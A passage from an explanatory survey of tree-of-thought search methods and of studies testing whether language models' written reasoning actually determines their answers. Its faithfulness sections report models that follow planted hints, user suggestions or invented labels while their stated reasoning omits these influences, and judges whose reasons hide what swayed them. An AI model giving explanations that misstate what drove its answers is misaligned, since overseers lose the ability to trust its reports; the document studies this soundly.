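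The comparison also leaves open how much the tree structure contributed. The tree's passage was voted the best of five, all written from the best of five plans, while the chain-of-thought passage was a single sample. A fairer comparison would have used the winner of a vote among five or ten complete passages, with no vote on the plans. Yao and colleagues did test another simple method, in which the model reread and revised its passage up to five times. Starting from direct answers, this raised the score from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above the tree's score, without any branches. Revising the tree's passages raised their score to 7.91. A passage from the tree cost about $0.32, compared with $0.07 for one chain of thought.

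### Mini crosswords

Each crossword has ten clues, and every square holds a letter. Yao and colleagues used 20 of these puzzles, taking every fifth one from a longer list because neighbouring puzzles share clues. Many answers are obscure, such as SALLE for a hall or IRADE for a Turkish decree.

In the depth-first search, the generator receives the current board and lists possible words with a confidence level for each. The program turns these levels into weights (1 for "certain", 0.5 for "high", 0.2 for "medium" and 0.1 for "low") and adds up each word's weights over several lists. It then tries the words in order of their totals, up to three from each board, and skips any that would change a letter already in place. After each new word, the evaluator judges every row and column that has at least two letters, and the program backtracks if any of them is judged "impossible". The search stops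 after 100 boards, and the answer is the board it reached with the most words placed.

This works as intended in one case from the first test game. The top clue asks for something to be done, and GPT-4 favors TASKS. With TASKS in the first row and the correct answer, MOTOR, in the second, the first column starts with TM. That column's clue is "To heap", and no English word fits, so the program should abandon this board and go back.

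| Method | Letters correct | Words correct | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree, best board visited | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| Tree without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

The tree solved 4 of the 20 games and got 60% of the words. The direct and chain-of-thought figures are averages over ten replies per game, so they don't reflect the benefit of repeated sampling. As a rough check, taking the best of the ten replies for each game in the released log of direct answers raises the average from 14% to 20.5% of the words, still far below the tree. The ordinary prompts also had a small advantage, because their worked examples included the answers to some of the games' clues, while the tree's generator had no worked examples. All ten direct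 replies to one game contain IRADE, which the prompt had supplied.

The lower rows of the table give results for altered versions of the system. If someone who knew the solution had picked the best board from each search, the program would have solved 7 games instead of 4, so in three games it found the solution and then returned a different board. Without backtracking, the share of correct words fell to 20%, barely above the chain-of-thought result. That version also stopped after 20 steps instead of 100 and could overwrite letters, so the lack of backtracking may not explain the whole drop.

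Without pruning, the search got fewer words right (41.5%) because many of the 100 boards it was allowed to explore built on words that could not be right. It still reached the full solution in four games, but returned only one of those solutions. The search with pruning could not solve three of those four games, apparently because the evaluator had cut off the path to the answer.

### A correct word judged impossible

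Yao and colleagues traced some of these failures to rare words. The correct answer to the top clue in the first game is AGEND, an obsolete form of "agendum". GPT-4 treated it as a misspelling of "agenda" and rated it impossible. So besides rejecting a board with TASKS for a good reason, the program could also wrongly reject a board with AGEND.

The code made this mistake worse because, to save calls, it stores each verdict and reuses it whenever the same clue and letters come up again. Once GPT-4 had rejected AGEND, every later board that contained the full word received the same verdict. The program also keeps its stored verdicts from one game to the next, and the same clue and answer occur in the eleventh test game. The search could still reach the solution if the last word placed completed AGEND, because the program records a board's words and score before backtracking from it. This fits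 an observation by Yao and colleagues that the evaluator sometimes rejected words on boards that were in fact solved.

Readers can find such an error in the stored tree. For each board the search reached, the log lists the words placed so far, the board's score and the number of verdicts of each kind. Anyone can rebuild the board from the words, and a separate file contains the evaluator's replies. If AGEND is on a board where the search stopped, the generator proposed the word and the evaluator's verdict was wrong. If AGEND never appears, the generator didn't propose it. Readers can't make this distinction from an ordinary reply. The ten direct answers to the first game all start with TASK, TASKS or "ACTIO", and they don't show whether GPT-4 didn't know the right word or knew it but chose another.

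In this one step, the verdict certainly causes the program to backtrack. With a different verdict, it would have continued from the same board. Running the search without pruning tested this link, and it changed which games the system solved. The log is less informative about the model itself, because GPT-4's remark about a misspelling is also generated text and may or may not describe what led the network to write "impossible".

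### Easier questions and the choice of tasks

Yao and colleagues also tried the method on 100 questions each from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. They gave the model no worked examples and followed the creative-writing procedure, with strategies in place of plans. On GSM8K, direct answers were right 51% of the time, chains of thought 86% and the tree 90%. On StrategyQA, the respective figures were 73%, 82% and 83%.

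With 100 questions, a gain of one or four points could easily be due to chance. Yao and colleagues had expected little improvement because GPT-4 already did well on such problems with a chain of thought, and StrategyQA depends more on knowing facts than on reasoning. They didn't report self-consistency results for these questions, though it would have been a natural comparison, since a majority vote over twenty chains needs about as many replies as the tree.

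The large gains therefore come from tasks that Yao and colleagues selected because GPT-4 failed at them, and that divide neatly into steps. In the Game of 24 and the crosswords, an evaluator can also recognize a dead end partway through, though for the crosswords it has to know the words. The experiments can't establish how well the method works on the many practical problems that lack such early signs of failure. The flaws in a plan for a new product, for example, may appear only after someone has carried it out.

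These results also don't show that a language model was a sensible tool for the puzzles. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* counts 4! × 4³ = 1,536 ways to order four numbers and choose the operations between them. An ordinary program can try them all almost instantly, even with every placement of brackets, and that study used one to generate every solution to every game. The 74% success rate shows that GPT-4 did much better inside a search than on its own.

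Yao and colleagues varied the search by changing the beam width, the pruning and the model in each role, but they did not test whether the thoughts were faithful. They did not edit a plan to see whether the passage followed the change, or corrupt an equation to see whether the final answer changed.

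## 2023: first tests of whether written steps decide the answer

Yao and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that readable thoughts improve "the interpretability of model decisions". How much they help depends on whether a reader wants to understand how the program uses the scores, what text passes from one call to the next, or what happens inside a single call.

### What a tree records

The program's decisions can be fully inspected because the scores show exactly why each state survived. Suppose three states in the Game of 24 score 21.001, 20.002 and 2.001, and the program keeps two. Anyone can work out, without running the model again, that if the lowest score had been 40.001, that state would have survived and the one with 20.002 would not. The record is just as exact when a verdict is wrong, as with the correct crossword word that GPT-4 rejected.

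Only text passes from one model call to the next. Sharon points out that a sequence of thoughts in a tree both defines a position in the problem and serves as the context from which the model generates the next thought. The Game of 24 search passes on only the position, as the remaining numbers.

In the creative writing task, by contrast, the model could write its passage from the task alone. The prompts in Hugging Face's tutorial show that the second call receives the whole original task, including the four required sentences, with the chosen plan added at the end. In the tutorial's example, the plan and the passage both describe a gymnast who dreams of becoming an astronaut. But two other plans that GPT-4 wrote separately for the same sentences also have one character who does handstands and goes into space, so it might have written much the same passage without this plan. To find out,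 someone would have to swap in a different plan and see whether the passage changed.

The log doesn't show what decided the output of a single call. When GPT-4 votes on plans, it is prompted to analyse the options and then name the best one, and the program uses only the name. If GPT-4 praises a plan's smooth transitions in its analysis, the transitions may have decided the vote, but so may the plan's length or its place in the list. It is similarly uncertain whether the steps in an ordinary chain of thought decide its answer, and researchers began to test this in 2023.

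### Influences that the explanation leaves out

One approach is to plant a cue in the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions the cue. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) summarises Turpin and colleagues' work as showing that, with the biased examples, the final answer fitted the bias while the chain gave a different explanation. Turpin and colleagues also found that models justified answers biased against certain demographic groups without mentioning the bias.

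In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran versions of both tests on an assistant built from the same base model as Claude 1.3. When the user wrote "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong option, accuracy fell by 21.3 percentage points with a chain of thought and 16.6 points without one, so writing out the reasoning gave no protection. In the chains they checked, the model never referred to the suggestion. Making A the answer to every example lowered accuracy with a chain by only 1.2 points, compared with 4.7 in Turpin and colleagues' experiments on Claude 1.0. The two studies used different questions and prompt formats, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

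A drop of 21.3 points means that, on at least a fifth of the questions, the suggestion turned a right answer into a wrong one. The chains didn't disclose this, but the answers may still have depended on the written steps, as in the earlier train example. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It takes chains that fail the disclosure test, replaces each one with three dots, and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. This is a reasonable test of causal dependence, but someone reading such a chain would still not learn why the model made its mistake.

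Planted biases also reveal only the influences that an experimenter has thought of, in prompts designed to mislead. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used no planted biases in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% in one production model, but much lower in the reasoning models tested. The researchers suspect an underlying preference for "yes" or "no", which none of the arguments would reveal.

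### Cutting and altering the chain

Lanham and colleagues changed the chain rather than the question. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model, trained to be a helpful assistant, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains for each question, most three to six sentences long. After each chain, the researchers prompted it for the single most likely answer.

One algebra question says that 30% of "Huhulians" own at least one TV and that 24% of those own at least four. It asks what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. The model's chain multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 and gets 7.2%, which is one of the options. Lanham and colleagues altered chains like this in four ways:

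- **Truncation.** They cut the chain after each sentence in turn, starting with no chain at all, and asked for the answer. If the answer is already the same early on, the model probably wrote the rest after the conclusion was settled.
- **Adding a mistake.** Another model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the original model continued from there. In the example, 24% became 20%. The model went on to get 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.
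- **Filler.** They replaced the chain with rows of dots of various lengths.
- **Paraphrase.** A model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of the chain, and the original model continued from the new wording.

The table gives the results of the first two tests. Each score is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

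| Questions | Truncation | Added mistake | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
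| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Having the full chain instead of none changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions. The same model, writing in the same style, therefore relied heavily on its steps in algebra and hardly at all in science.

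If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the model was using the text, though some changes may be chance, because the model writes a new continuation after the mistake and two continuations of the same text can end differently. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the chain or corrected the error as it continued, or the error may not have mattered. Lanham and colleagues judged at least 80% of their mistakes plausible. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who used a similar procedure, thought a little over two thirds of their altered chains contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer. Both experiments therefore probably understate how much the models used their chains.

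Truncation has a similar weakness. If the answer stays the same when later sentences are removed, the model could have reached it without them, but it may still have used them when they were there. If removing the last sentence changes the answer, the model may have been copying the answer from that sentence, since chains nearly always state their answer near the end. Lanham and colleagues warn that reasoning written after the conclusion could still be faithful, and that reasoning written before it might not be.

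The dots and the paraphrases test whether a chain helps through something other than its readable content. Rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, even when they were as long as the longest chain, and on some tasks they slightly lowered it. That agrees with Wei and colleagues' earlier test and suggests that extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit of a chain. The model might still do some unstated computation while it writes meaningful sentences. Paraphrased chains led to almost the same accuracy as the originals, so the model does not seem to depend on information hidden in its exact choice of words. This doesn't show that the chain is a true account of the model's reasoning, because rewording a rationalisation would have just as little effect on accuracy.

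Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to observe the model's internal reasoning, so they couldn't check the results of any of these tests against it. Readers also can't use averages to judge whether a particular chain is trustworthy. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), Shen, Wang and colleagues had two experts label more than 1,000 chains. Of the 790 chains with correct answers, the experts labelled 185 unfaithful. They couldn't see the internal reasoning either, so they relied on visible signs, such as skipped steps or one-sided explanations. If a model had guessed the answer and then written a flawless argument for it, they would probably have labelled the chain faithful.

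### When the model doesn't need its steps

In Lanham and colleagues' table, the answers depended most on the chain in tasks where the model did worst without one. The researchers suspected that a model that can already answer a question has little use for the steps, so they compared how often models of different sizes changed their answers when they used a full chain instead of none. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. The smallest models didn't fit this pattern on most tasks, probably because they couldn't yet benefit from a chain.

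The pattern was clearer in addition problems, where Lanham and colleagues could set the difficulty. The model added between two and sixteen numbers of two or three digits. Chains made less difference in larger models and on easier sums. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes later studies with a compatible finding, that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

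However, the gain in accuracy from a chain is a poor guide to how much the answers depend on it. A chain raised accuracy on the logic questions by only one point, yet those questions had the second-highest dependence in the table. On HellaSwag, it lowered accuracy. A chain can change many answers with little or no gain in accuracy if it makes about as many wrong as it corrects.

If trees follow the same pattern, the thoughts should matter a great deal in the Game of 24, where GPT-4 solved only 7.3% of the puzzles directly. On StrategyQA, GPT-4 was right 73% of the time without writing any steps. It could have had the answer to most of those questions before the search began, and the strategies in the tree might have had little effect on its answers.

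### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether the model would rely more on its reasoning if that reasoning were organised differently. They compared a chain of thought with two ways of splitting a question into subquestions, using 300 questions from each of four sets: OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, StrategyQA and the yes-or-no questions in HotpotQA, which require several facts.

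One of their example questions is whether the bands The Shins and Paramore formed in that order. In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model writes and answers a subquestion about each band in turn, all in one continuous text. In *factored decomposition*, the model first writes only the subquestions. Each one then goes into a new call that includes neither the original question nor the other subquestions. If a subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model inserts that answer into it and the process repeats. In a last call, the model is given the original question with all the subquestions and their answers (1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore), and chooses an option.

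The separation is meant to keep out influences that the model wouldn't mention. If a user says that Paramore came first, that claim shouldn't affect the date the model gives when its prompt contains only "When was the band Paramore formed?"

| | Direct answer, with examples | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
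| Sensitivity to truncation (0 to 100) | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an added mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when every example answer is A | −7.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

Because both kinds of decomposition use subquestions, the last two columns show what the separation adds. It made only a small difference to the test with mistakes, where most of the improvement came from the question-and-answer format. Perhaps the format makes it more obvious what follows from each step. For truncation, nearly all of the improvement came from the separation. The user's suggestion produced the sharpest contrast, since subquestions in a single context made the model more susceptible than an ordinary chain, while separate contexts cut the drop to less than half that of the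 chain. (Radhakrishnan and colleagues put the small gain in the bottom row down to noise.)

Some of the suggestion's effect remained, probably because the call that produces the final answer still includes the original question. The model can then disregard subquestion answers that don't fit the user's view. Creswell and Shanahan had prevented this in 2022 by keeping the answer from depending directly on the question.

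Separating the contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with a chain of thought, and kept only a third of the chain's advantage over direct answers. Some subquestions made no sense on their own, and the model sometimes repeated one it had already failed to answer. At other times the answers supported more than one option, and the model picked one without explaining why. Missing context also led to an error in the Game of 24, when the evaluator approved the result of an illegal move.

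In another experiment, users stated an opinion about philosophy, politics or language-processing research when introducing themselves, then asked a related question. Answers unaffected by the user's opinion would disagree with it about half the time. The model's answers disagreed in 4.7% of cases with a chain of thought and in 14.7% with separate contexts. But when Radhakrishnan and colleagues read the reasoning, they found that it openly discussed the user's views and tried to match them, so the influence was disclosed. Separate contexts seem to have reduced the agreement only because the subquestions left out the user's opinion. The researchers concluded that this was not clear evidence of greater faithfulness. Separation blocks whatever the subquestions leave out, which can be a misleading hint or information the model needs.

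The study covered one model and four sets of questions, and its ranking of the methods depends on how one weighs the tests. Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged the tests and rated answering subquestions in a single context as more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought. Someone worried mainly about hidden influence from users would reverse that order. The case for answering subquestions in separate contexts is stronger, because that method did best on every faithfulness test in the table.

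### Applying the results to trees

No published study appears to have run these tests on tree-of-thought prompting. Lanham and colleagues expected their methods to carry over, because in a tree the model also uses the steps it has written to produce later ones, but they didn't try it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) examines self-consistency, which has many chains but no evaluator or pruning. Any conclusion about a tree's faithfulness is therefore an inference from other methods, and it applies better to some parts of the tree than to others.

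The separate calls in the Game of 24 resemble factored decomposition, but each call gets even less context. If a user added a misleading remark to the puzzle, it would not reach the later calls for new equations, because the program copies only the numbers. In creative writing, every call for a plan or a passage would include the remark. It could bias all five plans in the same direction, and a vote among them would not correct that.

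The closest evidence on the step from plan to passage comes from *Breaking the Chain*, by Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026). They had twelve models write an intermediate structure, such as a grading checklist or a step-by-step trace of a short computer program, and then a decision that follows from it by a fixed rule. They then edited the structure and had the model decide again with the original task still in view. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, gave an output that matched its own program trace 74% of the time, but it matched both the original trace and, after the edit, the edited one in only 16% of cases. It had apparently worked out the output from the program and ignored the trace.

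Models generally followed edits that corrected a mistake even less often than edits that made the trace wrong, though ignoring the latter is arguably sensible. Telling models to treat the structure as the most reliable source didn't consistently help. In most cases, having them pass the structure to an external tool that applied the rule almost closed the gap between their consistency before and after an edit. A search program acts on scores in much the same way as that tool acts on the structure. In creative writing, nothing similar ensures that the passage follows the plan, so a good plan followed by a good passage is weak evidence that the plan produced the passage.

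The evaluator's reasons are the least tested part. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two texts that carried invented labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. For creative writing, swapping the dates shifted the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text by 71 percentage points, and GPT-4o's rate by 16. The dates did not appear in either model's reasons. An evaluator in a tree could plausibly omit such influences too. But the models in this study gave their choice before the reason, so the reason could not have produced the choice. In Yao and colleagues' voting prompt, the analysis comes first and might decide the vote. To test that, someone could stop GPT-4 just before it names a plan, edit the analysis to favour a different plan, and count how often the vote changes.

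## 2023 to 2024: other ways to branch, score and search

In Yao and colleagues' method, the evaluator writes a verdict on each state, the program permanently drops all but the best few, and each path continues separately. Other designs changed each of these parts, mainly to get better answers. The changes also affect which written steps an answer has to depend on.

### Guided beam search

Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, kept the beam but replaced the written verdict with two probabilities. *P* is the probability that the model gave a step when it wrote it. For *C*, the program shows the model the step and asks, as a multiple-choice question, whether it is correct. *C* is the probability of the option that says it is. The score of a path is a product over its steps:

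E = Πₜ Pₜ^λ × Cₜ^(1−λ)

With λ = 0.5, the setting they used throughout, each step contributes the square root of *P* × *C*. Suppose one candidate has *P* = 0.64 and *C* = 0.25, and another has *P* = 0.25 and *C* = 0.81. They contribute 0.4 and 0.45, so the second ranks higher even though the model was less likely to write it. On GSM8K, using only one of the two probabilities lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 74.5% or 77.1%, depending on which they kept.

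The program also prunes partly at random. It draws the states to keep with probabilities proportional to exp(E/τ), where τ is a temperature. If only one of the two candidates above can be kept, the better one is chosen 62% of the time at τ = 0.1 and over 99% of the time at τ = 0.01. A slightly lower-ranked state therefore has some chance of surviving, and the final answer can be chosen by a vote across the varied paths that result.

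For arithmetic, the model wrote each step as a line of Python, and an interpreter ran the finished program. With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, guided search raised accuracy on GSM8K from 72.0% to 80.2%. However, a majority vote over sampled programs reached 80.4% with 7,400 tokens per question, about a quarter of the 27,700 that guided search used. The best version of guided search reached 85.5% but used 550,000 tokens per question.

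A comparison using the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, with similar amounts of computation for each method, is more informative. Guided search scored 46.1% on GSM8K, against 41.8% for the majority vote, and also led on the other four arithmetic sets. It was 0.4 points behind on two sets of commonsense questions. Xie and colleagues attribute the commonsense results to shorter chains, which have fewer steps at which a check can stop an error. Their Codex results fit that explanation, since the gain on GSM8K was 5.5 points on problems with fewer than seven steps and 9.8 points on those with nine or more.

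*C* can also depend on things other than correctness. In one problem, two people use a quarter and a half of a 364-yard skein of yarn. A program that added the fractions and multiplied by 364 got the right answer, 273, but scored poorly, apparently because of its variable names. Another problem asked whether the Norse goddess Freya could be a combination of Athena and Aphrodite, and the expected answer was yes. A chain that answered no, because Athena and Aphrodite are Greek, scored well.

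### Monte Carlo tree search

A beam search gives each state one chance to survive. Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs have used for Go, returns to the same states many times and records how well each branch has done. Each round has four phases:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program repeatedly moves to the most promising child until it reaches a state that it has not yet expanded.
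2. Expansion: the generator writes several next steps from that state, which become its children.
3. Simulation: the program continues quickly from there to a complete solution, without adding every alternative to the tree.
4. Backing up: the program scores the result and updates the value of every state on the path from the root.

Selection has to balance branches that have done well against branches that the program has hardly tried. The usual rule picks the child with the highest value of

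mean value + c × √(ln N / n)

where *n* is the number of visits to the child, *N* is the number of visits to its parent, and *c* sets how much the program favours exploration. The square root is large for a child with few visits, and it grows slowly while the program is visiting the child's siblings.

Suppose a state has had 12 visits. Branch A has a mean value of 0.6 after 10 of them, and branch B has a mean of 0.5 after the other 2. With *c* = 1:

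- A: 0.6 + √(ln 12 / 10) = 1.10
- B: 0.5 + √(ln 12 / 2) = 1.61

The program tries B, even though its mean is lower. If that attempt scores 0, B's mean falls to 0.33, but its total, 1.26, is still higher than A's 1.11, so the program tries B again. After another 0, B's total falls to 1.06 and the program goes back to A. A beam of width 1 would have kept A and dropped B at the start. With *c* = 0.1, the original totals would have been 0.65 for A and 0.61 for B, and the program would have stayed with A.

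The search never rules out a branch permanently, since B's total will rise again if the program keeps visiting A. But the budget may run out before the program returns to B. The search also can't find a step that the generator never wrote.

### RAP: the model predicts the results of its own steps

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, applied this algorithm to language models in the same month that tree-of-thought prompting appeared. Their system, RAP (Reasoning via Planning), uses one model both as an agent that suggests actions and as a "world model" that predicts the state each action leads to. The same model also supplies some of the rewards.

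One of their tests was Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which a player moves blocks one at a time to build given stacks. The program lists the legal moves, and the model describes how a move changes the arrangement. The reward for a move combines the probability the model assigns to it with the number of goal conditions the new arrangement meets. This table gives the share of problems solved, grouped by the minimum number of moves needed. All rows except GPT-4's use LLaMA-33B, a much weaker model.

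| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| Chain of thought, best of ten plans | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| Chain of thought, GPT-4 | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP, 10 rounds | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| RAP, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |

Overall, RAP solved 64% of the problems with 20 rounds, while GPT-4 solved about 48%. They did almost equally well on the longest problems. Some of RAP's advantage probably comes from its ordinary code, which allows only legal moves and counts the goal conditions exactly. A model writing a chain of thought has to avoid illegal moves and track the goal conditions itself. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of this code from the benefit of the search.

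In one example, chain of thought and RAP both began by putting an orange block on a red one, which met one goal but blocked another. Chain of thought continued from that move, and its plan failed. After making the same mistake in its early rounds, RAP tried other first moves and found a plan that worked.

For GSM8K, an action in RAP is a subquestion and the state is the set of values worked out so far. The model answers each subquestion several times, and the share of answers that agree becomes part of the reward. Ten rounds of search gave 48.6% accuracy, versus 46.8% for self-consistency with ten chains, and combining the answers from all ten rounds raised RAP's accuracy to 51.6%. A round of RAP takes many more model calls than a single chain, so comparing ten rounds with ten chains favours RAP.

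A test on logic puzzles scored both the answers and the proofs. Chain-of-thought prompting gave the right true-or-false answer 87.8% of the time but a correct proof only 64.8% of the time. RAP, which uses search, scored 94.2% and 78.8%, so on at least 15% of the puzzles it gave a right answer without a correct written proof.

RAP's written states can affect later steps in the same way as the remaining numbers in the Game of 24. When the program uses the model to estimate how likely a move is in Blocksworld, it can show the model only the current arrangement of blocks, so earlier moves affect the estimate only through that arrangement. But the arrangement is itself the model's prediction. If the prediction misses that a block has moved, every later step can build on the error, and the program may accept a plan that would fail with real blocks.

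### LATS: feedback from an environment

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the predicted states with real results where possible. Its system, LATS, is for tasks in which a model acts on something outside itself, such as a website, a search engine or a program being tested. A state contains the task, the actions taken so far and the resulting observations.

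The main change is that the evaluator scores a state only after the program has carried out the candidate action and returned the result. A model that would have rated a piece of code highly before it ran can lower its rating when it sees an error message. The score combines the model's own rating with a self-consistency measure. If a complete attempt fails, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the program adds it to the prompts for later attempts. Unlike a value backed up through the tree, a reflection can influence branches that share no steps with the failed one.

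With GPT-4, LATS solved 92.7% of the short programming tasks in HumanEval, a record at the time. With GPT-3.5, it averaged 75.9 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. That was 22.1 points higher than ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting along a single path. LATS also doubled ReAct's performance on the multi-step questions in HotpotQA, but it received feedback from an environment that had access to the correct answer, which isn't possible for a question nobody has answered yet.

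The search also has to be able to return to an earlier state. In a text-only problem, the program can do this by sending the earlier text again. Resending text can't undo an email that an agent has sent or real money it has spent, and Zhou and colleagues restricted their work to tasks that a program can reset.

Observations in the log are more trustworthy than thoughts because the model didn't write them. If the log contains a failed test, the code did fail that test. The reflection that follows is the model's account of the failure, and the log doesn't show whether it identifies the real cause.

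### Merging branches

In all of these searches, branches never rejoin after they split, so the model can't use a good idea from one in another. *Graph of Thoughts* (2023) lets the program combine several thoughts into a new one. The new thought has a link from each thought that went into it, so the structure is no longer a tree, where a thought has only one parent. A thought can also link back to itself, which means the model revises it.

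Sorting is the standard example. To sort 7, 2, 9, 4, 1, 8, the program can split the list into 7, 2, 9 and 4, 1, 8. The model sorts the halves separately, giving 2, 7, 9 and 1, 4, 8, and then merges them into 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 9.

Some invented probabilities show why this could help. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of sorting each half of a longer list correctly, and so a 25% chance of sorting the whole list correctly in one attempt. With five attempts at the whole list, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. With five attempts at each half, the chance of getting at least one correct version of each is (1 − 0.5⁵)², or 94%. The ten half-length replies contain about as much text as five full ones. The calculation assumes that a program picks out the correct halves, which is easy for sorting, and that the merge never fails.

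Many tasks don't split so cleanly. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (2024) describes a related method, Branch-Solve-Merge, in which the model itself proposes the subproblems, solves them independently and merges the results. The method has the same structure as the factored decomposition that Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested, and the same risk of separating parts that depend on each other.

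Merging also makes the record harder to interpret. The steps behind an answer form a single path in a tree, but in a graph they include everything that fed into each merge. Each merge is another model call, which may ignore some of its inputs. A program can detect that a merged list lacks the 8, but if the model is given three essay drafts to merge and uses only one, the graph will still show three parents.

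### Writing the search in one context

In *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023), the model writes out a whole search, including the dead ends, in one context, without the external program. For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, such a search could begin with 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. It could try 13 − 10 = 3, note that 3 and 13 give only 39, 16 or 10, and return to the original four numbers. It could then try 13 − 9 = 4 and 10 − 4 = 6, and finish with 4 × 6 = 24.

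Searching within a single context takes one model call, while an external search program may need hundreds. It also lets the model use information from a failed branch, which separate calls don't have unless the program passes it on.

The drawbacks are the same as those of Hulbert's three-expert prompt. Rejected attempts can influence later steps, and nothing forces the model to search. It may write failed attempts just because searches usually include them.

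### Trained step scorers

Another option is to train a separate model to do the scoring. Creswell and Shanahan had done this in 2022, and such a scorer is now usually called a process reward model. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from an outcome reward model, which scores only complete solutions. A search that relies on outcomes alone gets little or no guidance until it reaches the end of a path.

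A process reward model needs training examples with a score for each step, and having people write them is slow. The survey by Wei and colleagues describes growing use of Monte Carlo tree search to produce them automatically. For instance, if a model completes the same partial solution 20 times and 15 completions reach the known answer, the partial solution can get a label of 0.75. This label measures how often this model succeeds from that point, so a wrong step from which the model usually recovers would get a high label, and a sound step towards a difficult proof might get a low one.

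A scorer of this kind may estimate either the quality of the latest step or the chance of success from the current state, and the choice affects which branches are pruned. In the Game of 24, 4 + 9 = 13 is correct arithmetic, so a scorer that checks steps should approve it. But it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24, so a scorer that estimates the chance of success should reject it. Some systems combine both, such as AlphaLLM, which uses a weighted sum of these two scores and a score for the outcome.

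A trained scorer usually returns only a number, so it gives no explanation that might mislead a reader, but the reader also can't see why a branch was pruned.

### What each pruning rule keeps

Sharon classifies these designs by how they generate thoughts, prune states, measure cost, estimate promise and recognize a solution. The classification distinguishes three pruning rules that are easy to confuse. Yao and colleagues used two of them, a beam across each whole level of the tree and a threshold on the score. The third, local pruning, keeps the best few children of each parent.

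Suppose one parent's children score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another's score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The last column of this table assumes a different tree, in which each state has ten candidates and the program keeps three where the rule sets a number to keep.

| Rule | States kept in the example | States at the fifth level |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, best two overall | 0.9, 0.8 | 3 |
| Local, best one per parent | 0.9, 0.6 | 243 |
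| Threshold of 0.55 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | Anything from 0 to 100,000 |

The beam takes little compute because its total size grows in proportion to the depth, but here both surviving candidates have the same parent. If that parent contains a mistake, the search has lost every alternative. Local pruning guarantees each parent a descendant, so the tree still grows exponentially (3⁵ = 243). A threshold adapts to the quality of the candidates, but it works only if scores mean the same thing everywhere in the tree. It would be useless with an evaluator that rates nearly everything 0.7.

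Any of the three can discard the only state that leads to a solution. The beam discards it if it is the state scoring 0.6, local pruning does if it is the one scoring 0.8, and all three do if it is the one scoring 0.5. A score is an estimate made before the path's outcome is known, and the program doesn't normally return to a state it has pruned. Generating the state again may not help, because the model writes different continuations each time.

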